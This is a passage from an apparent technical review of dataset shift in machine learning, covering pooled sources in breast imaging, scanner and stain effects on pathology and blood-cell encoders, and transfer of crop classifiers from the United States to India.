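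Dadrast and Usefi (2026) created this situation on purpose in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing*. They trained two networks to tell whether a magnetic resonance image shows a tumour. All the training images with tumours came from a Duke University collection, and all those without came from fastMRI, a collection made for research on image reconstruction. They tested the networks on a third collection, MAMA-MIA, which covers several hospitals. Accuracy was 50.5% for one network and 52.7% for the other, because both labelled nearly every image as showing a tumour.

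The researchers then added fastMRI images to the tumour class and Duke images to the other class. With the same networks and training settings, accuracy on MAMA-MIA rose to 84.6% and 88.8%. The sources were still unevenly distributed, since Duke supplied 84% of the tumour images and 29% of the rest. Partly breaking the link between source and class was evidently enough to make the networks detect tumours.

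The experiment is good evidence that a link between class and source does harm. It is weaker evidence for pooling sources, because the mixed training set was also larger and Dadrast and Usefi did not train a network on Duke alone. Duke, like MAMA-MIA, contains images with and without tumours, so training on Duke alone might have produced much of the gain.

### How easily a classifier recognises the source

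A classifier can learn to recognise the source instead of the class only if the images contain recognisable signs of their source. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested this with a game called Name That Dataset. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 popular collections, and it correctly identified the source of new images 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. When they used only cropped images of cars from five collections, a classifier still identified the source 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Some of the differences were in content, such as the many side views in Caltech-101 and the many racing cars in ImageNet, and correcting for light or contrast would not remove them.

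Larger and more varied collections have not made it harder to identify which collection a picture came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) tested this with three collections of internet pictures: YFCC, CC and DataComp. A neural network identified the collection for 84.7% of new pictures, whereas 20 machine learning researchers averaged 45.4% and guessing would give 33.3%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. As a control, Liu and He split one collection at random into three parts, and accuracy on new pictures stayed at chance. A linear probe still reached 76.2% on a network trained on none of the three collections and without dataset labels, so ordinary image features contain information about the source collection.

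Liu and He concluded that the network used more than low-level traces of image processing, because it still did well on blurred, noisy and recoloured pictures. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) disputes this. The pictures in the three collections have different original sizes, so shrinking them all to the same size leaves different traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave networks trained to identify a picture's collection 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. The networks assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp. Resizing the real pictures in two steps, which blurs such traces, reduced accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%.

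In another test, they shrank each picture, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences correctly identified the collection each picture came from 88–89% of the time, more often than networks trained on the pictures themselves. The differences still contain fine edges, but little of what a person would use to describe a scene.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped DINOv2 features into three clusters without using the collection labels. The clusters matched the collections for only 47% of pictures, which they take as a sign that the collections differ little in content. But clustering finds the largest groupings in the data and can miss a smaller, consistent difference. A linear probe on the same features identified the collection for 66.9% of pictures. The probe's accuracy matters more for mixed-source training, because a classifier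 trained with labels can use any direction in the features that helps it classify.

Differences that reveal an image's source do not by themselves harm a classifier. In the two-feature example, the centroids of the same class in A and B are four standard deviations apart, so one could identify the source within either class 97.7% of the time, but the classifier trained on an even mix is still 95.0% accurate on both sources. Such differences do harm when the source also predicts the label, which often happens when researchers add cases of a rare disease from other collections.

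### Adding cancers to screening mammograms

Breast screening is a typical case, since most women screened are healthy. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) used 5,997 examinations from the screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador, only 149 of them suspicious. They added biopsy-confirmed abnormal cases from two public collections, CMMD (digital images from China) and CBIS-DDSM (scanned film). Neither collection includes normal screening examinations, so all the normal examples came from Newfoundland and Labrador.

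The classifier was a linear probe on a network already trained on mammograms. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues cropped all images in the same way and rescaled each image's pixel values to run from 0 to 1. They always tested on images from the screening programme and used one decision threshold throughout, chosen for the classifier trained without added cases. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal images that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of normal images that it does not flag.

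| Abnormal cases added to the training set | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.737 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| From CMMD | 0.644 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| From CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| From both | 0.620 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

All three reductions in AUROC were statistically significant, although the test treated the four views from one examination as independent. The researchers then used the same network with a new linear layer to identify which collection each image came from. The average AUROC was 0.9998, so the sources remained almost perfectly distinguishable after cropping and rescaling.

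Since AUROC fell, the added cases must have changed the classifier's weights, not just its threshold. A link between class and source could cause this. Suppose that the classes in A differ only in the second feature, by one standard deviation, that B is again offset by (4, 0), and that B supplies 90% of the abnormal cases and no normal ones. If LDA gives both classes equal weight, its AUROC on A falls from 0.76 to 0.62, because the offset turns the weights towards the first feature, which is only noise within A.

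This resembles the mammography results, and Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues explain them in much the same way. However, another of their tests fits that explanation badly. They tested the classifiers on sets that combined normal screening images with abnormal ones from both the screening programme and the added collections. A classifier that had learned to recognise an image's source should rank the images from the added collections far above the normal ones. In the two-feature version, its AUROC for those images would be 0.998. The actual AUROCs for the three mixed test sets were between 0.648 and 0.653.

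Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues take these low scores as further evidence that the added cases did not help. The scores also make it unlikely that the classifiers had simply learned to recognise the source. The added cases were mostly obvious disease, so they may have taught the classifiers little about the subtle signs that matter in screening, but that would not explain the poor scores on the added collections either. The study establishes that the sources are recognisable and that adding these cases lowered accuracy, but not that the first caused the second. Testing this would require normal images from the outside sources, so that each source could supply both classes.

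### Targets unlike any of the sources

Pooling sources may not improve performance on a new source, even when every source contains both classes. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five kinds of network to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, using three collections of retinal photographs from different hospitals. When the networks trained on one collection, mean AUROC was 0.913 on held-out images from that collection and 0.702 on the other two. Training on two collections and testing on the third gave 0.695, no better than training on one.

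Changing the colours helped more than pooling collections. Stronger random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue during training raised the figure for single sources from 0.702 to 0.754, and matching the colours of every image to a reference gave 0.755. The two-feature example suggests that this is because a second collection adds one offset, while random colour changes add variation in several directions, some of which may match the new camera. Unequal class mixes may also have made pooling less effective. In one collection, 56% of the images show glaucoma, compared with 26% and 35% in the others, so a collection's typical colours give some information about the label.

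Rahman and colleagues also checked how much of the loss came from a misplaced threshold. For the networks trained on one collection, they chose a new threshold using labels for a tenth of the target images. The average of sensitivity and specificity rose only from 0.616 to 0.639, so most of the loss came from how the networks ranked the images.

More images from the same sources may not help either. In *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell birds from cats using upright pictures and pictures rotated by 60°. They then increased the number of training pictures and measured the error at other angles. The error fell steadily for small rotations but not for large ones, and at some angles it rose again as the training set grew. Blurred pictures gave a similar result. When they trained on two styles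 of picture, such as paintings and sketches, the error on a third style fell quickly for some combinations and hardly at all for others.

Their explanation is that more data reliably helps only when the target lies within the convex hull of the sources, meaning some weighted mixture of them would reproduce it. In the two-feature example, more images only make the classifier's estimated weights more exact, so a larger even mix of A and B brings accuracy on the unseen source at (0, 4) closer to 51.9%. But the convex hull is too strict a limit for a linear classifier, since pooling still raises accuracy from 50.0% to 86.0% on the source at (8, 0), which lies outside the hull.

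The same study also found that more data can help. When the researchers trained on CIFAR-10 pictures and tested on reduced ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes, or the reverse, the error fell steadily as the training set grew. Two collections can therefore be recognisably different but similar enough that training on one improves classification of the other.

Liu and He found a small advantage for pooling across six internet collections. They trained networks without class labels to match altered copies of the same picture, keeping the total number of training pictures constant. Training on a mixture of all six gave the lowest average loss, 1.871, compared with 1.912 for the best single collection. But the mixture included pictures from every test collection, so none of them was a new source. On each collection, a network trained only on that collection did better than one trained on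 the mixture. On DataComp, even training on LAION alone gave a lower loss than the mixture (1.787 against 1.822), probably because both collections draw on the same archive of web pages.

A supposedly new medical dataset may also contain images from the training pool. For *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) searched 565,000 3D scans from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs. A good result on a held-out collection therefore means little until someone has checked for shared images.

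The most favourable results for pooling come from aerial and satellite photographs of land use. In *Cross-dataset Learning for Generalizable Land Use Scene Classification*, Gominski, Gouet-Brunet and Chen tested a network on each of eight collections after training it on the other seven. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 97%, with up to 45 classes. They argue that researchers have probably overestimated the gap between such datasets.

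Gominski and colleagues, however, used five labelled images of each class from the target to compute new class centroids and covariances, then assigned every other image to the nearest class. Shifts in the centroids between source and target therefore could not misplace the boundary. The results show that a network trained on several sources can produce features that separate the classes in a new dataset, but not that a boundary learned from the sources still works there. They also depend on the few target labels, since average accuracy fell from 82% to 65% with one labelled image per class instead of five.

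## Blood cells and tissue slides: the same content through different instruments

Two collections of photographs rarely show the same objects, so a drop in accuracy between them can come from the content as well as the camera. With microscope slides, a laboratory can isolate the effect of the instrument by putting the same slide through several scanners and comparing the features.

### How stain and scanner alter the pixels

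Most tissue is nearly colourless, so laboratories dye thin sections with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The result varies with the staining protocol, the concentration of the reagents and the processing of the tissue, according to *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*. Scanners also differ in colour response, resolution, compression and software.

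A dye absorbs light in proportion to what reaches it, so the share x of light that passes through falls exponentially with the amount of dye. The optical density o = −log x is therefore proportional to that amount. If a second laboratory leaves k times as much dye in the tissue and its scanner records g times as much light, the density becomes

o' = ko − log g.

This change is affine in the logarithm of the pixel values, not in the pixel values themselves. With 20% more dye, tissue that let through 50% of the light lets through 44%, and tissue that let through 10% lets through 6%. A straight line through these two cases would give 81% for pale tissue that used to let through 90%, but the true figure is 88%. The formula is a simplification, since the two dyes can vary separately and compression and sharpening don't follow it.

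### The same slides on five scanners

Radiologists seldom scan a patient twice just to compare machines. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) therefore split seven datasets by scanner manufacturer, trained models on one part and tested them on the other. AUROC fell by an average of 0.097 for magnetic resonance imaging, 0.067 for X-rays and 0.02 for computed tomography. Because the two parts contained different patients, some of the drop may not be due to the scanners.

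Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, removed this ambiguity by scanning the same breast tumour slides on each of five machines. The slides came from 384 patients at one Stockholm hospital. Two of the machines were the same model, which served as a control. The researchers computed features with 14 encoders, networks with fixed weights that turn an image into a feature vector. Thirteen were pathology foundation models, which are large encoders trained mostly on unlabelled tissue images, and the other was a ResNet trained on ordinary photographs.

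The first measure of displacement was the cosine distance between the feature vectors of two scans of the same slide, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The ResNet had the smallest distances, but only because it gave all slides similar vectors. A displacement is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the spread of the vectors across different slides.

As a second measure, the researchers took each slide's feature vector from one scanner, found the closest vector from another scanner, and counted how often both vectors came from the same slide. Between a Grundium and a Philips scanner, the match rate was 81.8% for the encoder CONCHv1.5 and 25.8% for Phikon-v2. Between the two scanners of the same model, it was nearly 100% for every encoder.

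A low match rate can result from a constant shift in the features, so it does not prove that the scanner scrambled them. Suppose five slides have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a single feature, and the second scanner adds 1 to each. Each of the first four slides now matches the next one instead of itself, but subtracting 1 would restore every match.

Thiringer and colleagues measured the effect on predictions by training classifiers on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an American archive with material from more than 40 sites. The classifiers predicted the tumour's grade and whether it carried each of three receptors. AUROC was mostly similar on all five scanners, although grading was consistently worse on the lower-magnification Grundium scanner. The assigned labels were less stable, with Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far the labels from the five scans agree beyond chance,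 ranging from about 0.4 to 0.85 depending on the encoder and the task. The predicted probabilities also differed systematically between most pairs of scanners.

A shared offset, which preserves the ranking of the slides, would produce this pattern. Training on many sites did not prevent it. The most stable encoders, CONCH and CONCHv1.5, were not among the most accurate, so the best encoder for stability may not be the best for accuracy.

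### Correcting with matched scans

Matched scans also remove the main weakness of recentring, which is that a change in class mix can distort the estimated offset. Both scans of a slide contain the same tissue, so if xᵢ and xᵢ' are the features of slide i on two scanners, the mean of xᵢ' − xᵢ estimates the common offset. In the earlier example, where a change in class mix hid a rise of 8 in brightness, matched images would differ by exactly 8. If the pairs were labelled, one could also check whether each class moved by the same amount.

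Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, studied such offsets in PLISM, a collection of consecutive tissue sections with 13 staining conditions, each digitised on seven scanners. They plotted the H-Optimus-0 encoder's features for 225 pieces of colorectal tissue along their two main directions of variation, once for each scanner. The clouds of points had similar shapes and seemed to differ mostly in position, as they would if changing the scanner shifted every point by the same offset.

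Filiot and colleagues nevertheless conclude that matching means or covariances can only partly correct the shift. They base this on the finding that the encoder's ability to match tissue across scanners develops over its last few layers, and that retraining made it appear about eight layers earlier. This shows that retraining changes the network deeply, but not that a simpler correction at the output would fail. They could have tested this directly by subtracting the mean difference between scanners and repeating the matching test.

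Retraining with matched scans usually uses a contrastive objective, which pulls together the features of the same tissue scanned on different instruments and pushes apart those of different tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses such an objective to train a small set of weights added to the encoder. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) add a contrastive objective while training for a specific task, and report that it reduces scanner bias.

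Filiot and colleagues retrained ten encoders with their own recipe. An index of how far tissue type outweighs medical centre among neighbouring features rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on average, out of a maximum of 1. Before retraining, automatic clustering of Phikon-v2's features grouped lymph-node images by hospital rather than by the presence of cancer. After retraining, it grouped them by the presence of cancer, even though none of these hospitals had supplied images for the retraining. Average scores on 63 slide-level tasks also improved, from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100. But the average linear-probe score on 16 tissue datasets hardly moved, from 83.2 to 83.3. Rearranging the feature space evidently did little for linear probes, which could already be fitted to the useful directions in it.

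An earlier paper, *Mind the Gap* (2022), also found that aligning features does not necessarily close the performance gap between scanners. Training on matched scans steadily reduced the distance between the scanners' features in the middle of a network that outlines tumours, but the differences in its performance remained. The network has connections that bypass the middle layers, and scanner differences may have passed through them. Every version of the network also did worst on the same scanner, even though all had trained on its images. Some instruments may record less of the information needed for the task.

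### Fifteen encoders on blood cells

Collections of blood-cell images come from different patients and laboratories, so they offer less control but a more realistic test. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, compared 15 encoders with fixed weights, including models specialised for blood cells or tissue and general image networks. The task was to distinguish five types of white blood cell. The source was the Acevedo collection, with 10,298 images of white blood cells from a CellaVision analyser. The targets were Matek, MLL23 (from a Metafer scanner) and Raabin (taken with a smartphone on a microscope).

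Linear probes scored a macro-F1 of 0.98 to 0.997 on held-out source images. On the target datasets, their average scores across the 15 encoders were 0.52 for Matek, 0.55 for MLL23 and 0.35 for Raabin. Sharma and Tapadiva identify MLL23 as the most shifted target, yet it had the highest average score, so the size of the shift did not determine how much performance fell. The source scores may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers did not split the images by patient.

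The best encoder on the source dataset was often not the best on other datasets. DinoBloom-L, a blood-cell specialist, ranked first on Acevedo but tenth on MLL23, where it scored 0.552. RedDino, developed mainly for red blood cells, scored 0.704 on MLL23. Choosing an encoder by source accuracy would therefore have given a score 0.15 lower than RedDino's on MLL23, though it would have been the best choice for Matek. DinoBloom-L's original training had included MLL23 images, so exposure to the target dataset did not guarantee good results.

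Sharma and Tapadiva then asked whether the type of classifier, or head, was responsible. They fitted several heads on the same source features. For each head, they ranked the 15 encoders on the source and on each target, then measured the Spearman correlation between the source and target rankings, which is 1 when the rankings are identical.

| Head | Average macro-F1 on the source | Correlation with Matek ranking | With MLL23 ranking | With Raabin ranking |
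|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard setting | 0.990 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Logistic regression, weakest penalty on large weights | 0.989 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Linear SVM | 0.990 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Nearest centroid | 0.890 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Nearest centroid by cosine | 0.892 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.943 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.34 |

Across all settings, the linear heads reached 0.97 to 0.99 on the source, but their correlations with the MLL23 ranking were only 0.13 to 0.38. One likely reason is that their source scores are almost identical. When 15 encoders score between 0.980 and 0.997, a few images can change their order, and that order has little to do with performance on another scanner. Centroid and nearest-neighbour heads score lower on the source, which leaves more room for real differences to appear.

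The geometry may also contribute. A linear head can gain accuracy on the source by using directions in which a small offset causes many errors, as in the two-band example. A nearest-centroid head cannot use those directions this way, so it may rely more on class differences that persist in other datasets.

The nearest-neighbour head is still not a safe guide for choosing an encoder. On Raabin its correlation was only 0.34, and choosing an encoder by its source score lost 0.129 in macro-F1, compared with 0.064 for the linear probe. With 15 encoders, a correlation must also exceed about 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A head can also rank the encoders consistently while all of them perform badly. A modest set of labelled images from the intended instrument is a better basis for the choice than small differences in source score.

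The same study allows a rough estimate of how much a common offset contributed. Sharma and Tapadiva standardised the target features with statistics that gave each predicted cell type equal weight, and tested this on the three targets with six class mixes each. The gain averaged 0.059, and the average was positive in all 18 cases. Ordinary standardisation on the target gained 0.032 but reduced performance in six cases, mainly where neutrophils dominated, as they do in normal blood. Balancing the statistics with true labels instead of predicted ones raised the gain to 0.098.

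That is the most this kind of correction could achieve, and the loss from source to target averaged about 0.5, so most of the loss must have another cause, such as class-specific offsets or missing detail. The errors on MLL23 are consistent with this. A probe on DinoBloom-B recognised only 16% of lymphocytes and called 57% of them neutrophils, whereas a probe on the general network DINOv2-B recognised 82% of them.

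### Tissue encoders across medical centres

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten foundation models with 2,000 small images from TCGA, covering five organs and five centres. For each image they found the 50 nearest others in feature space and computed

robustness index = neighbours of the same organ / neighbours from the same centre,

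with both counts added up over all images. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Logistic regression on the features identified the centre with 93–99% accuracy and the organ with 69–83%.

The centre an image came from also influenced the errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong organ, de Jong and colleagues checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of them would come from the same centre as the test image, but for Phikon-v2, the closest ones came from that centre in more than 95% of cases. Every centre also supplied training images, so the experiment did not measure how accuracy changes at a new hospital.

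Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, extended the comparison to 20 encoders and three benchmarks. For each image, their margin compares the distance to the nearest images of the same tissue type from other centres with the distance to the nearest images of another type from the same centre. A positive margin means that tissue type outweighs the centre. These are four of the encoders on 20,400 lymph-node images, with accuracy averaged evenly over classes:

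| Encoder | Tumour or normal, nearest neighbours | Centre, nearest neighbours | Median margin | Images with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |

CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumours equally well, but their margins are at opposite ends of the scale. Thirteen of the 20 encoders had a positive median margin, an improvement on the 2025 results, but all of them still had some images for which the centre had more influence than the tissue.

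### Recognisable instruments and misplaced boundaries

As with pooled sources, a classifier does not necessarily fail when its features reveal which instrument produced an image. In the earlier two-feature example, with class centroids at (0, 0) and (3, 3), the source can be identified within either class 99.8% of the time when the offset is (4, −4), but accuracy stays at 98.3% because the offset runs parallel to the boundary. With an offset of (1.5, 1.5), the source can be identified only 85.6% of the time, but accuracy falls to 75% because the centroid of class 0 moves onto the boundary.

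A linear classifier identified the dataset with at least 99% accuracy from every blood-cell encoder tested, even though the researchers had given each dataset the same class mix. Its accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much macro-F1 the encoder lost on the target datasets (Spearman correlation −0.09). *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) reports that models trained to detect dividing tumour cells on images from a single scanner had an average F1 of 0.683 on that scanner and 0.325 on other scanners. Similarly, a standard measure of how easily a classifier can tell two datasets apart did not reflect this loss.

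Grisi and colleagues seem to report the opposite, since the more accurately their method identified the centre, the lower an encoder's margin was (correlation −0.94). But they used nearest neighbours, which identify the centre reliably only when it strongly affects distances. A linear classifier can find the centre in any direction, however little of the variation it explains. They also measured a margin based on distances, not accuracy at a new hospital.

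The margin does matter when centre and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. Higher margins were associated with smaller losses in linear probes that had learned the centre as a shortcut. This agrees with the earlier calculation for unevenly pooled sources, where a longer offset added more to the apparent difference between classes.

### Stain normalisation and each image's own statistics

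Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of every slide to match a reference before the slide enters the encoder. Batch correction removes average differences between centres from the encoder's features. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues combined the two in their study of 20 foundation models, and accuracy still dropped across medical centres. Like recentring, both methods can remove real differences between tissues, since a slide crowded with tumour nuclei is bluer than normal tissue even with identical staining.

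Colour may also be the wrong thing to correct. When Sharma and Tapadiva artificially altered the stain of blood-cell images, DinoBloom's features hardly changed, but its probes failed on real images from another scanner. De Jong and colleagues object more generally to correcting features afterwards. They argue that hospitals treat different patients, so the directions that encode the hospital probably overlap with those that encode disease, and removing the hospital directions would damage the disease information. The gains from retraining on matched scans suggest that the overlap is not always harmful, but matched scans come from the same patients, while a correction between hospitals must work across different patients.

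Training on labelled slides from the new hospital avoids this difficulty. In *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024), adding even a small share of target-site images to the training set quickly improved performance.

Another option is to standardise each image with its own statistics, which requires neither labels nor a batch. If the optical density o changes to ko − log g, standardisation cancels both k and g, just as recomputed statistics cancel a gain and an offset in batch normalisation. It also discards the overall darkness of the image, which may carry information about the tissue.

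Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Field for Histopathology*, describe a network that standardises optical densities once with source statistics and once with the image's own, then learns how to blend the responses. They tested it on CAMELYON17-WILDS, a benchmark of 455,954 small lymph-node images from five Dutch hospitals, training on three hospitals and holding out two.

| Model | New patients, training hospitals | First held-out hospital | Second held-out hospital |
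|---|---|---|---|
| Siddique and colleagues | 93.4% | 84.5% | 86.8% |
| Convolutional network | 91.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |
| Small vision transformer | 89.2% | 76.1% | 67.3% |

At the first held-out hospital, the convolutional network found only 25% of the tumour images but correctly classified 93% of the normal ones. These errors suggest a misplaced boundary, but the network's AUROC also fell, from 0.978 to 0.735, so moving the threshold would not have fully restored its performance. The models differ in many ways besides standardisation, so the comparison cannot show how much standardisation contributes to the new model's advantage. The two held-out hospitals contributed only eight and nine patients, so the new model's AUROC of 0.936 at the first has a wide 95% interval, from 0.83 to 0.98.

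## Crop maps carried from the United States to India

Satellite images of crops on two continents can differ in soil, field size, growing season and light, whereas tissue images from two hospitals differ mainly because of the instrument. LACIE's analysts met this problem between segments of a single growing region. The reason for using a classifier trained in one place on another is the same as it was then, because some countries have plenty of labelled fields and others have few. The United States has a crop label for nearly every field in every year in the Cropland Data Layer, which the Department of Agriculture makes from satellite images and farmers' reports.

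The features are new, however. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025) introduced a network from Google DeepMind that condenses a year of observations of each 10-metre square of land into an embedding, a vector of 64 numbers. The network uses optical images, radar, laser measurements, climate records, elevation and text about places. Users download the vectors, one for each square and year since 2017, and train a simple classifier on them.

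Within one region, the class centroids of these vectors are far enough apart to be useful on their own. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a nearest-centroid rule distinguished cultivated land from other land in Maine with 90.2% accuracy, compared with about 93.7% for a more flexible classifier.

Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping*, tested whether a classifier fitted on these embeddings in one country works in another. The American data came from five counties in California, Kansas, Nebraska, Illinois and Mississippi. The Indian data came from smallholder fields, 94% of them in Uttar Pradesh, during the winter season that ended in spring 2021. The transfer test used maize, rice and wheat, the three crops common to both datasets, from about 1,900 American and 2,400 Indian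 fields.

For comparison, Goyal and colleagues computed three small sets of features from Sentinel-2 satellite images. The spectral set contains a field's median reflectance in six bands. The NDVI set describes how green the field becomes and when. The harmonic set contains the height and timing of a smooth wave fitted to the season. They classified the fields with a random forest of 200 decision trees. Each tree classifies a field by comparing one feature after another with a threshold, and the forest combines the trees' votes.

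### What NDVI cancels

NDVI stands for normalised difference vegetation index. With N for near-infrared reflectance and R for red,

NDVI = (N − R)/(N + R).

Leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared, so a dense crop has a high NDVI and bare soil a low one. If the light or the sensor multiplies both bands by the same gain g, g cancels from the numerator and denominator. A crop with R = 0.05 and N = 0.45 has an NDVI of 0.80, and so does the same crop at 60% of the brightness, with R = 0.03 and N = 0.27.

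Added light does not cancel. If haze adds h to both bands, the difference stays the same but the sum grows:

NDVI' = (N − R)/(N + R + 2h).

With h = 0.05, the crop's NDVI falls from 0.80 to 0.67, and that of bright soil with R = 0.20 and N = 0.30 falls from 0.20 to 0.17. Both values shrink by a sixth, so the crop's, which started higher, falls further. The same offset in both bands therefore shifts the index by a different amount for each class, and the gap between crop and soil shrinks from 0.60 to 0.50. Real haze adds more to the red band than to the near-infrared, which lowers the crop's NDVI further. The index also requires the gain to be the same in both bands. Goyal and colleagues used images already corrected for the atmosphere, so haze should have mattered little in their test.

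### The best features at home were among the worst abroad

The scores below are macro-F1. Within each region, Goyal and colleagues trained on four fifths of the fields and tested on the rest, rotating which fifth they held out. For tests across continents, they trained on all the source fields, scaled the features with the source's statistics, and averaged the scores over several random seeds.

| Features | Within the US | Within India | US to India | India to US |
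|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bands | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| NDVI | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Harmonic | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| AlphaEarth embeddings | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| All four sets combined | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The embeddings clearly outperformed NDVI within each country but did much worse than NDVI in both transfers. Adding the other features did not fix this.

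Part of the American score of 0.98 comes from recognising places. In the sample, 98% of the rice fields are in the Mississippi county and 96% of the wheat fields are in the Kansas county, so a classifier given only the name of the county scored 0.71. A stricter test left out each county in turn and used alfalfa, maize, soybeans and winter wheat. Embeddings still scored 0.83, compared with 0.36 to 0.45 for the three other sets. Classifiers using seasonal curves confused maize with soybeans in over 40% of cases, compared with 2 or 3% for those using embeddings.

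The class centroids also hardly moved from year to year within the American counties. The cosine between a crop's centroids in different years averaged 0.92. A forest trained on data from 2017 to 2021 scored 0.95 on the same fields in 2022 and 2023, so the problem came from the change in location.

### One answer for nearly every field

In a run with a single random seed, both forests almost always predicted the most common crop in their training data when tested on the other country, a pattern that macro-F1 does not show. The forest trained on American embeddings classified 96% of the Indian fields as maize, which made up 66% of the American fields. The forest trained on Indian embeddings classified every American field as wheat, which made up 83% of the Indian fields.

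The scores in that run, 0.10 and 0.16, are therefore close to those of a constant answer. Calling every Indian field maize would score 0.07, and calling every American field wheat would score 0.16. Calling every Indian field wheat would do better, at 0.30. NDVI did carry information about the crop, since the American forest used it to recognise 77% of Indian maize and 86% of Indian wheat, although it recognised none of the rice.

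The embeddings' performance varied with the classifier. When trained on the United States and tested on India, they scored 0.23, 0.31 and 0.35 with three alternatives to the random forest. The best of these scores is only slightly above that of always answering "wheat". NDVI beat the embeddings with all four classifiers in both directions.

### A unit error and a failure that standardising did not repair

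The spectral bands did even worse than the embeddings because the two tables stored reflectance in different units. The median blue-band value was 40.5 in India and 0.064 in the United States. After scaling with American statistics, the Indian values lay far beyond every threshold in the forest, so all the fields took the same branches and the forest classified them all as rice. The same happened in the other direction.

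A change of unit multiplies every value by a constant gain, and standardising each region with its own mean and standard deviation removes that gain. With this step, the spectral scores rose from 0.03 and 0.02 in the single-seed run to 0.20 and 0.34. These scores are still poor, but the unit error no longer contributes to them.

The same standardising step did not improve the embeddings' results, which stayed at 0.10 and 0.16. If each of the 64 numbers in an embedding had only shifted or stretched between the countries, standardising should have recovered at least some of the loss.

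The crops occur in very different proportions in the two countries, which weakens the test because a changed class mix distorts any correction based on overall means. In the one-band example, if maize is at 40 and wheat at 60 in both countries, the two crops occur in their actual proportions, and each country is standardised separately, Indian wheat falls almost exactly on the American boundary and about half of it is classified as maize. But macro-F1 would still be about 0.33 in either direction, even with no rice recognised, which is well above what the embeddings achieved. NDVI, standardised on the same fields, scored 0.45 and 0.53. A common offset is therefore unlikely to explain the embeddings' failure. Class-specific offsets or a changed class direction would fit better, and comparing the vector from maize to wheat in the two countries would help to distinguish these explanations.

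Goyal and colleagues also tried to correct for the class mix directly. Their method starts from the source's proportions, uses them to adjust the predicted probabilities, averages the adjusted probabilities over the target to get new proportions, and repeats. This works only if the predictions contain some information about the crop. Suppose there are two crops, 66% of the source is maize, and the classifier gives every target field a 90% probability of maize. The estimated share of maize is 90% after the first round, 98% after the second and over 99% after the third, whatever the true share. The actual estimates also converged on a single crop, maize for India and wheat for the United States, and the embeddings scored 0.07 and 0.16. Recalibrating the forest's probabilities beforehand gave the same scores.

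Standardising lowered the harmonic features' scores from 0.49 and 0.62 to 0.35 and 0.20, so their lead over NDVI depended on how the researchers scaled the data.

A further test casts doubt on the idea that NDVI succeeded because it resists changes in gain. When Goyal and colleagues standardised each region and also removed the features that record dates, such as the day of peak greenness, NDVI's scores fell to 0.26 and 0.27. Giving the same answer every time would score up to 0.30 in India and 0.27 in the United States. Much of what carried over was evidently the timing of the season. But standardising had also removed the absolute level of NDVI, and no variant kept the levels while dropping the dates, so the contribution of the index itself remains unclear.

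### Fifty local fields per class

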